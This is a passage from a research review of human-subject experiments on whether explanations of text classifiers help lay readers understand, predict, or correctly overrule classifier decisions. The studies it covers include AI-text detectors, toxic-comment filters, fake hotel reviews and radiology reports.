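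For document statistics, a designer could easily provide an equivalent of the pie chart, such as the share of AI-written essays among training essays that average 24 to 28 words per sentence. The patterns are harder to replace, because common phrases containing words from a category could accompany that category's count, but no short phrase illustrates an average sentence length. The closest substitute would be whole essays from each class, but participants in Qu and colleagues' study did not choose the right sentiment more often after reading whole reviews.

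### Facts that readers supplied themselves

A person who reads an explanation correctly may still believe that it contains more than it does. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) set out to measure this in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*. They used a public dataset of diabetes patients to build models that predict whether someone has a high or low risk of disease from up to seven measurements, including glucose, blood pressure and body mass index (BMI). These models don't classify text, but their features are numbers with names, so an explanation built from them is more like a list of document statistics than a highlighted sentence.

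The 200 participants lived in the United Kingdom, and 79% said they knew nothing or next to nothing about machine-learning algorithms. About half saw explanations of a logistic regression model, and the rest saw explanations of a decision tree, which predicts using a series of yes-or-no questions. Xuan and colleagues chose these models because anyone can inspect how they work. The explanations were therefore completely faithful to the models, so the researchers could rule out inaccurate explanations as the cause of participants' false beliefs.

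Each participant saw four kinds of explanation, each for a different patient and a different disease:

- **Feature importance** was a bar chart of how much each measurement matters to the model overall.
- **A decision surface** was a map of how one patient's prediction changes as two measurements vary and the others stay fixed.
- **A counterfactual** was a sentence giving the smallest change that would reverse the prediction, such as lower values for glucose and BMI.
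- **Model architecture** was the model itself, shown as an equation with a table of weights or as a tree diagram.

After each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer from the explanation". They could check one statement against the explanation. An example for the bar chart in the logistic regression group is that the model uses all seven measurements and that glucose is the most important. The other statement was about something the explanation did not show, such as whether a higher BMI and insulin level would increase the predicted risk. The bar chart shows how much BMI matters but not whether a higher BMI raises or lowers the predicted risk, so the correct answer was "cannot infer".

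| Explanation | Correct on what it showed | Correct on what it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | 85% | about 24% |
| Feature importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| Model architecture | 50% | about 27% |

The figures marked "about" are estimates from the regression coefficients that Xuan and colleagues published. Guessing at random among the three possible answers would be right a third of the time. For three of the four explanations, participants seem to have done worse than that on the open statements, because they thought they knew the answer.

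Part of the reason may be that people dislike answering "cannot infer", which can feel like admitting defeat. Participants chose it for fewer than two of their eight statements on average, although it was correct for four. The estimates above imply that they chose it about 28% of the time when it was right and 19% when it was wrong, so they were only slightly able to tell what can't be inferred from an explanation.

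On a scale from 0 to 100, participants' average confidence was 72 for statements about what the explanation showed and 67 for statements about what it left open. For the first kind, participants who answered correctly were more confident than those who did not. But for the second kind, those who wrongly answered "true" or "false" were more confident than those who recognised that they couldn't tell, and the difference was significant for statements about feature importance and model architecture. Participants who did better on the first kind of statement did not do significantly better on the second.

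The results only partly support Xuan and colleagues' conclusion that the explanations people understand most easily are also the most misleading. Decision surfaces and feature importance were easier to understand than counterfactuals, and participants were more likely to read too much into them. But model architecture was the hardest to understand, and participants did not recognise its limits significantly more often than those of the two easy explanations. Each participant also saw only one statement of each kind per explanation, so some of the differences may be due to the particular statements. The gap between the two columns is much better established than the ranking of explanations within each column.

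One of the false inferences would be easy to make about a text classifier. Participants who saw a decision surface or a counterfactual tended to agree that the two measurements it mentioned were the most influential. For the decision surface, the researchers had picked the two at random from those the model used. In the invented case of the flagged essay, a teacher could truthfully tell the student that the essay would have passed with a little over four first-person words per 100. The student might well conclude that using "I" and "my" too rarely was the main reason for the flag, but long sentences contributed twice as much to the score.

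### From a contribution to a wrong correction

The bar chart in that experiment described the whole model, whereas an AI detector such as NOTAI.AI lists contributions to a single decision and the direction of each. For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people without machine-learning training about explanations of this kind. The program being explained scored applications for a higher credit card limit using six features, so the study again did not involve text. One of the explanations was a list of SHAP values for one applicant.

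All nine participants read the list correctly: they could name the features with the largest contributions and tell which had raised or lowered the score. When the interviewer asked what would happen if one of the features increased, which the list does not show, four participants inferred an answer from the contributions anyway. One reasoned that three features had contributed negatively, so "their values were low and we need to increase them". That may be true, but a negative contribution can just as well come from a value that is too high.

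The interviews suggest that supplying the missing information is not enough to prevent misunderstanding. Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025) proposed this remedy in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (explainable AI), pairing explanations so that one makes up for what the other lacks. But when participants saw three explanations side by side, which together answered every question, they often stuck with the one they liked best. If another explanation seemed to agree, they took it as confirmation, and if it didn't, they tended to ignore it. A chatbot that answered their questions with further explanations did not reliably correct them either, because it never told them that their first inference was unfounded.

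Xuan and colleagues then built a chatbot that tells users when the current explanation can't answer their question, gives the reason, and only then offers an explanation that can. In an online study with 316 participants, this significantly improved people's ability to recognise unsupported conclusions. The study suggests that people can learn what an explanation doesn't cover if someone tells them at the right moment, though the nine earlier interviews can't show how common the original mistake is.

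The same mistake could harm the student with the flagged essay. Suppose the detector lists "first-person words: +0.6 towards AI". The student correctly reports that first-person words counted towards AI, and decides to remove the few in the essay. But the +0.6 came from having too few of them. Removing the rest would raise the contribution to +0.9 and the probability of AI from 0.73 to 0.79. This student would still get full marks on a comprehension test that asked only which features had counted towards AI.

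## Experiments on whether readers can predict the classifier

A prediction test would have exposed that student's mistake. Someone who understands why the detector flagged an essay should be able to guess whether it will still flag the essay after the last few uses of "I" and "my" are removed, or whether it will flag a different essay. Researchers have run such tests since at least 2018, almost always with word weights. None of the tests below used document statistics, though one used a table of facts about people, which is similar in an important way.

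### Keeping the answer out of sight

In the simplest version of the test, participants see a text with its explanation and guess the classifier's output. But most explanations reveal the output. With the table for the invented essay, participants would only have to notice that the contributions towards AI outweigh the rest. They could get every answer right without learning anything that would help with the next essay.

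Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, therefore tested people on different texts from the ones they had studied. The procedure has four steps:

1. Participants study 16 texts, each with its correct label and the classifier's output, but no explanations.
2. They guess the classifier's output for 16 or 32 new texts, without looking back.
3. They return to the first 16 texts, which now come with explanations.
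4. They guess again for the same new texts, still without explanations.

The result is the change in accuracy between steps 2 and 4. The first round of guesses is needed because people can learn a lot from examples alone.

Hase and Bansal also chose the texts so that the classifier was wrong about half of them. Otherwise, participants could do well by ignoring the classifier and judging the texts themselves. For example, if a classifier is right about 90% of film reviews, a participant who can tell positive reviews from negative ones will match its output about 90% of the time, but only 50% of the time if half the outputs are wrong.

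In a second version, the counterfactual test, participants see a text and the classifier's output, then guess the output for an edited copy. They guess once without an explanation of the original decision and once with one. A student rewriting a flagged essay faces much the same task.

### Earlier tests with the explanation in view

Lay participants did well in an earlier test that left the explanation visible. Nguyen (2018), in *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, showed online workers film reviews and newsgroup messages with the 10 or 20 most influential words highlighted, and asked them to guess a neural network's output. For film reviews, they were right 80% to 87% of the time, depending on the method used to pick the words, compared with 52% when the highlighted words were random. For messages about Christianity or atheism, they were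 right 74% to 79% of the time, compared with 62% for random words. People could therefore use the highlighting to work out what the classifier had decided, but the test can't show whether they learned anything about how it would treat other texts.

Nguyen mainly wanted to know whether automatic measures could replace human tests. These measures delete the highlighted words, most important first, and record how quickly the classifier's output changes. Their correlation with the workers' accuracy was moderate at best, at about 0.37, and for one group of newsgroup messages it was in the opposite direction from the one expected.

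An explanation can do well on an automatic measure and still mislead people. For example, the classifier confidently labelled a message from an atheism newsgroup as Christian because of words like "thank", "mail" and "question", which were more common in the Christianity group. Deleting a few of these words changed the classifier's output, but the workers could not have known about this pattern, and they guessed "atheism", the message's real topic. Nguyen expected highlighting to work even less well on tasks where single words are poor evidence.

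In *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019) designed a separate task for each of three purposes that an explanation might serve. They compared seven explanation methods with two kinds of random highlighting. Each answer scored from −1 (wrong and confident) to +1 (right and confident). The table gives online workers' average scores on Amazon product reviews.

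| Purpose | Task | LIME | Best method | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justify a decision | Guess the class from the top three pieces of evidence, without the review | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.06 |
| Reveal a poor classifier | Pick the more reasonable of two classifiers from their highlighting | −0.02 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Help with uncertain cases | Guess the true class from evidence for and against, plus the classifier's probabilities | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

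LIME was very good at showing readers what the classifier had decided, but it did not help them tell which of two classifiers was worse, even though one scored 0.90 on a standard measure of accuracy and the other 0.81. Graduates and postgraduates who judged abstracts of scientific papers were only a little better at identifying the worse classifier, with a best score of 0.12. When two explanations were about equally sensible, participants tended to favour the classifier with more highlighted text.

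### Film reviews and income records

When Hase and Bansal hid the explanations during the test, most of the benefit disappeared. Their participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, so they were better prepared than most lay users. The five explanation methods included LIME and Anchor. Anchor gives a short rule, such as "if the text contains this word, the classifier will usually choose this class".

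One of the classifiers sorted single sentences from film reviews into positive and negative. Before seeing explanations, participants predicted its output correctly 63% of the time. Explanations changed this accuracy by between −2 and +4 percentage points, depending on the method, and no change was statistically significant. The margins of error were about ten points either way, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

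The other classifier used a table of facts about people to predict whether each earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants' accuracy started at 71%, and LIME raised it by 11 points. This was the only significant gain among the ten combinations of method and data. If no method had any effect, there would be roughly a 13% chance of at least one result this strong among ten. The ten combinations shared only 39 test sessions, so each figure comes from a few people.

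There is still good reason to expect a difference, because every record in a table has the same columns, so what a participant learns from one person's record applies to the next. A word explained in one review may not appear in any of the others. Document statistics are like table columns in this respect, since every essay has an average sentence length. The income result therefore weakly suggests that people might learn more from document statistics than from word weights, though it comes from data that isn't text.

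In the counterfactual test, with both kinds of data combined, the only significant gain (9.5 points) came from a method that shows a similar known case alongside the important features.

### Three detectors of AI-written text

In *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*, Schoenegger, Xia and Roth (2024) used a similar four-step test on a task much closer to the flagged essay. The texts were short answers to questions, some written by people and some by ChatGPT. Three existing detectors classified them, with accuracies of 99%, 92% and 74%. The explanations came from SHAP, LIME or Anchor and always concerned individual words.

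The 36 participants were computer-science students, from undergraduates to doctoral candidates, and 27 of them had never worked with explanation methods. Each participant saw one method applied to one detector. Schoenegger and colleagues paired each test text with a study text that had a similar explanation, to give participants a fair chance.

After each explanation, participants also rated three statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The last column shows how much they agreed, on average, that the explanation would help them predict the detector.

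| Method | Correct before | Correct after | p-value | "Will help me predict" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 75.5% | 77.8% | 0.55 | 2.84 |
| Anchor | 69.4% | 69.9% | 1.00 | 2.51 |
| LIME | 74.1% | 64.4% | 0.006 | 3.31 |

These percentages fit 216 answers per method, 18 from each of twelve people. SHAP's gain then amounts to five more correct answers and Anchor's to one, while the LIME group got 21 fewer right. (Schoenegger and colleagues report LIME's fall as 13%, which is relative to the starting score. In percentage points it is just under ten.)

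Participants nonetheless rated LIME highest on all three statements. The mismatch between ratings and predictive accuracy was greatest for the detector with 92% accuracy, which OpenAI researchers had trained on the output of GPT-2, an older language model. People who saw LIME explanations of this detector gave the highest ratings of any group, including an average of 4.0 for understanding why it made its decisions. Their accuracy also fell the most, from 68% to 57%. Hase and Bansal had likewise found no evidence that people predicted better after explanations they rated highly, though their data did not rule out a small link.

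LIME's explanations may have been poor, in which case participants may have learned the wrong lessons from explanations that looked clear. In one test of faithfulness, Schoenegger and colleagues spliced human and AI sentences together and checked whether the word with the greatest weight came from the kind of writing the detector had predicted. It did in 69% of the texts for SHAP, 55% for LIME, and 57% for random weights. LIME also gave quite different explanations when they ran it again on the same text. It did better in another test, where deleting its top words changed the detectors' decisions about as quickly as deleting SHAP's.

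LIME's harm is less certain than the p-value suggests. The statistical test treats the answers as independent, although each person gave 18. The fall in accuracy occurred with all three detectors but was not significant for any one of them. No group studied the texts a second time without explanations, so accuracy might have changed anyway, but that would not explain why LIME did so much worse than the other explanations. The choice of texts is also a problem because one detector was almost always right on them, so participants could predict it well just by recognising ChatGPT's style.

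The lack of a clear benefit is the firmer result. The participants were computer-science students who had just read instructions for interpreting the explanations, and lay users would probably not do better. Schoenegger and colleagues advise against using these combinations of detector and explanation in products for untrained users.

### Why word weights teach so little about style

Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that there are too many possible cues. A sentiment classifier relies heavily on words with an obvious meaning, like "terrific", while an AI-text detector may respond to small differences in how often a writer uses ordinary words, or to whole constructions. A list of influential words gives little idea of what those words have in common.

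In one example of this difficulty, participants studied a ChatGPT answer about automated decision-making and later had to predict the detector's verdict on another about predictive analytics. Both answers begin with a definition and mention uses "in a variety of" fields, followed by a list. If an explanation highlights "variety" in the first answer, the reader can't tell whether the detector is responding to that word, the phrase, the list after it or the textbook tone of the whole passage, and each guess leads to different predictions about other texts.

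This is plausible but can't be the whole explanation, because Hase and Bansal also found no clear gain on film reviews, where the cues are much more obvious. Memory may be another obstacle, since some of their participants said it was hard to remember during the test what they had learned from the explained examples. People may also have misread the weights, as readers did in the experiments with coloured words.

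Document statistics would remove part of the problem, because a detector uses the same few features for every text. But a fair test would have to give readers the values of those features for each new text, and nobody seems to have run one.

### Recent tests, often without people

More recent studies have not settled the question. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) describes a prediction test on beer reviews and news articles, with explanations based on broader concepts instead of single words. Participants could see the explanation while they guessed, so they could have found the answer in the explanation. The classifiers were also right on 80% to 90% of the chosen texts, so participants could have scored well by judging the texts correctly.

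Explanations in ordinary prose can also seem more helpful than they are. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question after seeing its answer to a related one. Adding GPT-4's explanation of the earlier answer raised their accuracy from 61% to 63%, while their average confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 out of 5. Some participants abandoned a correct guess because of a persuasive detail that was irrelevant to the new question. GPT-4 was answering questions, not classifying texts, and its explanations did not cite features. Still, systems like NOTAI.AI that turn feature contributions into fluent prose may also raise readers' confidence more than their accuracy.

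Other researchers have replaced the participants with language models, which are cheaper and faster. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) used one to predict how other models would answer questions about Wikipedia passages. Naming the most influential words changed the predicting model's accuracy by at most about one percentage point. Naming the most influential sentence raised it by 10 to 17 points, probably because isolated words lacked context.

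It is doubtful that such results apply to people. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the outputs of text classifiers that were wrong on half the texts. On several datasets, the models predicted more than 70% of the outputs correctly when they knew only the task and the class names, without explanations or examples of the classifier's decisions. Always giving the correct label would have scored 50%, so the models must have been making many of the same mistakes as the classifier. Adding explanations improved their predictions only a little.

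Hiding the class names created a new problem, because the best "explanation" was then one that merely revealed which class each code name stood for. Poché and colleagues recommend including extra classifier errors and checking for such leaks.

In the study with 28 volunteers, a language model used as a substitute for people made the same yes-or-no prediction as the human participant only about 60% of the time. Researchers continue to use the method, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) even supplies the explanations at test time. A highlighted "terrific" plainly suggests a label, although the paper defends the practice on the grounds that explanations naming only input features add no information that could leak the label.

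### Does a lay user need to predict the classifier?

A teacher needs to know when to disregard a detector's verdict, not to guess what it will be. *Show, Don't TELL* (2026), which presents a detector that gives specific evidence with each verdict, similarly argues that people need evidence they can check because they use detectors to make real decisions.

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, object that a prediction test also makes people pay attention to explanations they might otherwise ignore. They used photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged fat content. When participants had to predict the AI's judgments, they preferred and trusted explanations that showed similar meals. When they had to judge the fat content themselves with the AI's help, they preferred and trusted lists of ingredients,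 even though they were better at noticing the AI's errors when shown similar meals. Because the reversal was in preference and trust, it is a stronger argument against relying on ratings than against measuring predictions.

The best reply to the objection is that people who can't predict a system's decisions can hardly tell when to doubt them. For instance, a teacher who has noticed that the detector tends to flag formal writing has a reason to be careful when it flags a lab report.

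This reply is most convincing for people who use the same classifier repeatedly. It is weaker when a single explanation is enough to discredit a decision, as when a classifier counted "Posting" as evidence of atheism. But Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni tested something close to the ability to spot such flaws by asking people to pick the better of two classifiers, and on product reviews no method did significantly better than random highlighting.

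The student with one flagged essay has little use for predicting the detector's decisions in general, unless they want to revise the essay and need to predict how the detector will judge the new version. If they can't predict that, they can only change something and run the detector again, as the Anonymouth users did.

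## Experiments on whether readers make better decisions

Most people who see an explanation have a decision to make. For example, a teacher must judge whether a student wrote an essay, and a moderator whether a comment is abusive. Researchers have tested whether explanations improve such decisions, nearly always using explanations that highlight or list words or sentences. One experiment came closer to using document statistics by teaching people which kinds of words are more common in fake reviews.

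### Why more agreement is not better judgement

In these experiments, people usually see a text and the classifier's decision, then give their own answer. Researchers can count how often people agree with the classifier and how often they are right. Agreement can rise without accuracy rising, as in the invented figures below. In this example, a classifier sorts 100 texts into two classes and gets 80 right.

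| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right decisions accepted (of 80) | 72 | 76 |
| Wrong decisions accepted (of 20) | 12 | 16 |
| All decisions accepted | 84 | 92 |
| Correct final answers | 80 | 80 |

With only two classes, rejecting a wrong decision gives the right answer. Without explanations, readers accept 72 right decisions and reject 8 wrong ones, for 80 correct answers. With explanations, they accept 76 and reject 4, again for 80. They agree with the classifier more often but are no more accurate, and their overreliance grows from accepting 60% of its wrong decisions to accepting 80%. They also do no better than the classifier alone.

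Whether a change like this looks good or bad depends on how many wrong decisions the researchers include. Suppose explanations raise readers' acceptance of right decisions from 90% to 95% and of wrong decisions from 60% to 80%, regardless of how many decisions are wrong. If the classifier is right on 90 of 100 texts, readers' correct judgments rise from 85 to 87.5. If it is right on only 50, they fall from 65 to 57.5. The news experiment by Horne and colleagues was the extreme case because it included no wrong decisions.

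### Toxic comments

Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020), in *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, designed an experiment in which participants would not benefit from agreeing with the classifier. They took 96 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages and had 54 people rate each one. Another 480 people then guessed what share of the raters had called a comment toxic: less than 25%, 25% to 50%, 50% to 75%, or more than 75%. Each judged 48 comments and earned a small bonus for every correct guess.

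The classifier, a neural network, picks the correct band for 86% of ordinary comments, most of which are plainly harmless. For the experiment, Carton and colleagues chose comments so that the classifier would be right about only half of them, according to an earlier set of ratings. When new raters judged the same comments, many of the correct answers changed, and the classifier's accuracy fell to 38%. The instructions warned participants that the classifier was "not entirely reliable".

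The explanations highlighted in red the words and phrases that the classifier had used as evidence of toxicity. Comments it classified as harmless usually had little or no highlighting.

| What participants saw | Correct band | Same band as classifier | Toxic comments missed | Harmless comments called toxic | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment only | 54.4% | 43.2% | 27.6% | 17.9% | 10.2 |
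| Highlighting | 51.4% | 43.6% | 35.3% | 13.3% | 9.8 |
| Decision | 52.5% | 53.5% | 31.5% | 16.0% | 11.9 |
| Decision and highlighting | 52.4% | 53.3% | 33.7% | 13.9% | 10.0 |

When people saw the classifier's decision, they agreed with it ten percentage points more often but were no more accurate overall. They did better on comments the classifier had judged correctly and worse on those it had misjudged. Adding highlighting changed neither agreement nor accuracy, but it saved nearly two seconds per comment, which made up for the time people otherwise spent weighing the decision against their own opinion.

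Highlighting also changed the kind of mistake people made. Participants who saw highlighting without the classifier's decision missed significantly more toxic comments and raised significantly fewer false alarms than those who saw only the comment. Carton and colleagues suggest that these participants concentrated on the highlighted words and overlooked toxic content elsewhere. When participants also saw the decision, highlighting tended to make them question "toxic" decisions more, because they could dispute the phrases marked in red, and "not toxic" decisions less, because nothing was marked for them to dispute.

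Two more groups saw the decision with other kinds of highlighting. One saw only the most toxic passage highlighted. The other saw highlighting on words that a separate, simpler classifier had learned to associate with toxicity, whether or not those words had influenced the decision on the screen. These groups chose the correct band 52.6% and 51.8% of the time, so highlighting that did not explain the classifier's decision worked about as well as highlighting that did. Participants may have used the red words to decide where to look, without treating them as the classifier's reasons. However, about half the comments had little or no highlighting in any version, so the groups often saw much the same screen.

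The experiment was large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain in accuracy of five percentage points. It could have missed a smaller gain, but people who saw the classifier's decision were almost equally accurate with and without highlighting.

A more likely reason for the failure is that people can find the insults by themselves. The hard part was guessing how many others would take offence, and highlighting words in red doesn't help with that. It may even mislead readers. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that when a classifier wrongly flags a comment, SHAP sometimes gives most of the weight to one swear word or political term that is harmless in context. A reader would see the same kind of highlighting on a comment that really is abusive. Explanations that spell out what a comment implies may be more useful. *BiasX*, by Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues, reports improvements of 2.4%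 on difficult toxic posts with machine-written explanations of this kind and 7.2% with expert-written ones.

### Film plots and medical abstracts

Highlighted sentences helped people reject wrong decisions in an experiment with film genres. In *A Study of Explainability Features to Scrutinize Faceted Filtering Results*, Qu, Arguello and Wang (2021) showed 200 online workers plot summaries, each with two or three genres that a classifier had assigned, and asked whether all the genres were right. Participants judged ten films with each of four interfaces. Five of each ten had at least one wrong genre, so anyone who accepted everything would score 50%.

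Two of the interfaces let participants click on a genre to shade the sentences that pointed towards it. The program chose the shading by running the classifier on each sentence as if it were the whole plot. Two interfaces also showed the classifier's confidence in each genre as a percentage. The last column of the table is calculated from the published agreement rates.

| Interface | Correct answers | Right decisions accepted | Wrong decisions accepted |
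|---|---|---|---|
| Genres only | 57.7% | 81.0% | 66% |
| Confidence | 57.7% | 82.0% | 67% |
| Highlighted sentences | 60.4% | 80.0% | 59% |
| Both | 62.2% | 83.1% | 59% |

Only the two features together made people significantly more accurate than they were with the genres alone. But highlighting by itself significantly reduced how often they agreed with the classifier, and nearly all of that reduction was in cases where the classifier was wrong, which is the opposite of what happened in the invented example.

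The improvement was small, however. Out of five wrong decisions, people accepted about 3.3 without help and about 2.9 with both features. The latter is 59% of the wrong decisions, which is serious overreliance. Qu and colleagues report this figure as about 40%, but 40% is the share of accepted decisions that were wrong.

Highlighting can expose a classifier's mistakes. In one case, the classifier wrongly labelled a film as crime, and the sentence with the most influence introduced a Los Angeles insurance agent with a problem. The word "agent" probably led to the label. A reader who sees the sentence knows at once that an insurance agent is not the kind of agent that suggests a crime film.

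The benefit appeared greatest for difficult genres. For films labelled as period pieces, accuracy was 38% without help and 51% with highlighted sentences. Qu and colleagues suggest that the highlighting taught people what the label meant. But they tested 16 genres, and the difference was significant only for this one. With 16 tests, the odds are slightly better than even that at least one result would look significant even if highlighting had no effect. The other three of the four hardest genres showed weaker differences in the same direction.

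The same researchers later tried both features on harder texts and found no significant gain. In *Understanding the Cognitive Influences of Interpretability Features* (Qu, Arguello and Wang, 2023), 30 people judged whether medical abstracts belonged to topics such as "mortality" or "surgery". All had or were studying for a graduate degree in a scientific or technical field, but only eight had a background in biomedical science. Half of the classifier's decisions were wrong. Participants answered correctly 60.0% of the time without help and 63.1% with confidence values and highlighted sentences.

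The difference is 11 more correct answers out of 360. In the film experiment, which had 2,000 answers per interface, the two features together raised accuracy by 4.5 points, so the benefit may have been similar in both studies but too small to detect with 30 people. Participants' confidence in their decisions rose much more than their accuracy, from an average of 3.7 to 5.2 out of 7, although they still accepted about 46% of the classifier's wrong decisions, compared with 48% without help.

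In interviews afterwards, 25 of the 30 participants said they had used the highlighted sentences to question the classifier. Some described rejecting a topic because its keywords appeared only in a remark about future research. Others had accepted a wrong topic because they saw high confidence and the right keywords in the highlighted sentences. Twelve participants believed that a darker sentence contained more keywords, but a single influential word can be enough to darken a sentence. Some read a confidence of about 50% as "somewhat confident", although it means the classifier could hardly decide.

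People were also reluctant to reject a decision until they could see why it was wrong. One participant doubted that an article belonged under "surgery" but felt sure only after finding that it was about teaching surgeons online during the COVID-19 pandemic. This participant worked without highlighting, but a highlighted sentence about online teaching would have supplied the same reason, unlike a figure for average sentence length.

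### Radiology reports

Single words can also expose a mistake if they are odd enough. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, Genc, Ahsen and colleagues (2025) recruited 4,302 online workers in 2019 and asked each to judge whether one sentence from a radiology report described something normal or abnormal. The sentences were full of medical terms like "tympanic membrane", but a careful reader could often work out the answer from the rest of the sentence.

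One group had no help, another saw a classifier's answer, and a third saw the answer with a line naming the words it was based on. For example, a worker in the third group might read that the classifier associates "normal" and "clear" with a normal diagnosis. This is a word-weight explanation without the weights. Three workers judged each sentence under each condition, and the researchers took the majority vote as the answer. They used two classifiers, one right on 89% of the sentences and the other on 70%.

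Explanations raised the odds of a correct majority vote by about half. The gain was clearest for sentences that the group without help misjudged. The table shows how often the other groups judged these sentences correctly.

| Classifier's answer | Answer only | Answer with decisive words |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 76.4% | 88.9% |
| Wrong | 25% | 50% |

More agreement with the classifier could explain the first row but not the second, where agreeing leads to a wrong answer. Genc and colleagues found that participants often answered correctly despite the classifier's error when the words named in the explanation seemed irrelevant. Examples include "left" and "canal" as signs of an abnormality, and people can doubt that "left" indicates disease without having medical training.

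These results call for some caution because the published correlations imply that the second row rests on only about 50 majority votes, and Genc and colleagues used one-sided tests for both rows. They also interpret the results as people correcting their first impressions, but no participant gave an answer before seeing the classifier's. The "first impressions" came from different people, who were in the group without help.

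The paper's abstract also contradicts its results table about when explanations work. According to the abstract, they are more effective when the classifier is confident, but the table shows a clear benefit when its confidence was low and almost none when it was high. The table's result would be better for users, who need help most when the classifier is unsure, but it would be unwise to build on either claim until someone resolves the contradiction.

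### Hotel reviews that fool nearly everyone

Explanations have raised accuracy most on a task that people can hardly do. Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked online workers to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. The genuine reviews came from the travel website TripAdvisor, and other workers had written the fake ones about imagined stays. People who saw only the reviews were right 51.1% of the time, barely better than chance. A classifier that used only single words was right 87% of the time.

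Jeff Hancock, who studies deception, told NPR that the clues to a fake review are often in pronouns, prepositions and other small words, which readers ignore. Fake reviews differ from real ones in how often they use certain categories of words. For example, they refer to the writer more often and give less information about where things are.

Lai and Tan explained the classifier's decisions by highlighting the ten words with the largest weights in each review, using darker blue for larger weights. The colour did not show whether a word suggested a genuine or a fake review. Eighty people saw each version, and each person judged 20 reviews.

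| What participants saw | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Review only | 51.1% |
| Classifier's decision | 61.9% |
| Decision and two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake | 69.7% |
| Decision and highlighted words | 72.5% |
| Decision and the statement that the classifier is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

Highlighting without showing the classifier's decision improved accuracy only slightly, and the gain may have come from three example reviews that everyone saw beforehand. One participant noticed that the example with the most "My's" and "I's" was fake and tried to apply this pattern to the other reviews. So at least one lay reader came up with the idea of counting a category of words without being told about it.

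Seeing the decision added about 11 points, and highlighting added roughly another 11. But participants who saw the highlighting could have achieved nearly all of the second gain just by agreeing with the classifier more often. They accepted 78.7% of its decisions and were right 72.5% of the time. Someone who accepted the same proportion at random, without reading the reviews, would have been right about 71% of the time.

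The published figures imply that people who saw the highlighted words accepted about 79% of the classifier's correct decisions and 74% of its incorrect ones. The difference was not statistically significant. Highlighting therefore did little to help them spot errors, but their accuracy still rose because the classifier was usually right.

Lai and Tan also highlighted ten words at random. People still accepted significantly more decisions than they did with no highlighting, but fewer than with the real explanation (73.4% instead of 78.7%). Some of the persuasion evidently came from the mere presence of an explanation, and the rest depended on which words were highlighted. However, the higher acceptance with the real explanation doesn't show that people could tell when the classifier was wrong.

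Stating the classifier's accuracy had a similar effect. Lai and Tan falsely told some participants that the classifier was only 70%, 60% or 50% accurate. These participants still followed it more than those who saw no figure, even though a classifier with 50% accuracy is useless for this task. When participants were also told that 50% meant being right 5 out of 10 times, acceptance fell by about ten points, to roughly the level without any figure. If readers respond to document statistics in the same way, a figure such as "first-person words: 1%" could make a decision more convincing before they work out what it means.

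### Teaching people the rules

Perhaps the highlighting failed to help people spot errors because nobody had told them what it meant. *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (Lai, Liu and Tan, 2020) tried training people first, using the same collection of hotel reviews. The word "Chicago" was a sign of a fake review because people who imagine a hotel stay tend to name the city, while real guests mention particular places. This is easy to understand once explained, but hard to guess just from seeing the word highlighted in red.

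In the first experiment, 480 online workers judged 20 reviews without help. Five of the six groups had training beforehand. One group read a list of rules from scientific papers. According to these rules, fake reviews contain more verbs, superlatives and emotional words, and more mentions of things outside the hotel, such as a husband or a business trip. Genuine reviews contain more concrete detail about the rooms and the location. Other groups practised on ten reviews with highlighted words, and one group had both the rules and the examples.

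The rules are the closest thing to document statistics in this section's experiments. A rule about verbs refers to a word category count, although participants saw no actual counts. People who had read the rules answered correctly about 60% of the time, significantly more often than people without training but less often than the classifier, which was right 86% of the time. Practice examples worked about as well as the rules. Combining the two brought no significant further gain, although 90% of the people who had both said the training was useful.

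Interviews with 16 engineering graduate students, most of them computer scientists, help explain the modest result. All eight who read the rules remembered a few and tried to use them, but those who had only the rules found the list too long to memorise. All twelve who saw highlighted examples were confused about why particular words counted as evidence, and made up reasons to help themselves remember. One also reasoned that nobody would bother to write a genuine review of more than five lines.

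Readers probably faced other obstacles besides memory. The rule about verbs, like "Your sentences average 26 words", gives no normal value for comparison, and few people count verbs while they read. A program could easily supply both the count and the normal range, but Lai and colleagues did not test this.

In their second experiment, another 480 people all received the rules and the practice examples. This time, most of them also had help while judging:

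- **Highlighting in one colour** showed which words mattered but not which way they pointed. It brought no significant gain over training alone.
- **Highlighting in red and green** showed whether each word pointed to a fake or a genuine review. Accuracy rose from about 60% to about 70%.
- **Further additions** to the red and green highlighting were the classifier's decision, the option to reread the rules, and a statement of its accuracy. None of these raised accuracy significantly above the level with red and green highlighting alone.

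People could reach 70% without being told the decision, which Lai and colleagues see as an advantage because it leaves more of the judgement to them. But the colours reveal much of the decision. A reader who sees seven red words and three green ones can guess that the classifier chose "fake", just as participants in some prediction tests could read the answer from the explanation. Highlighting the words in one colour helped little, so the useful part was seeing which decision each word supported. People could use that without knowing why "Chicago" or "my" was suspicious.

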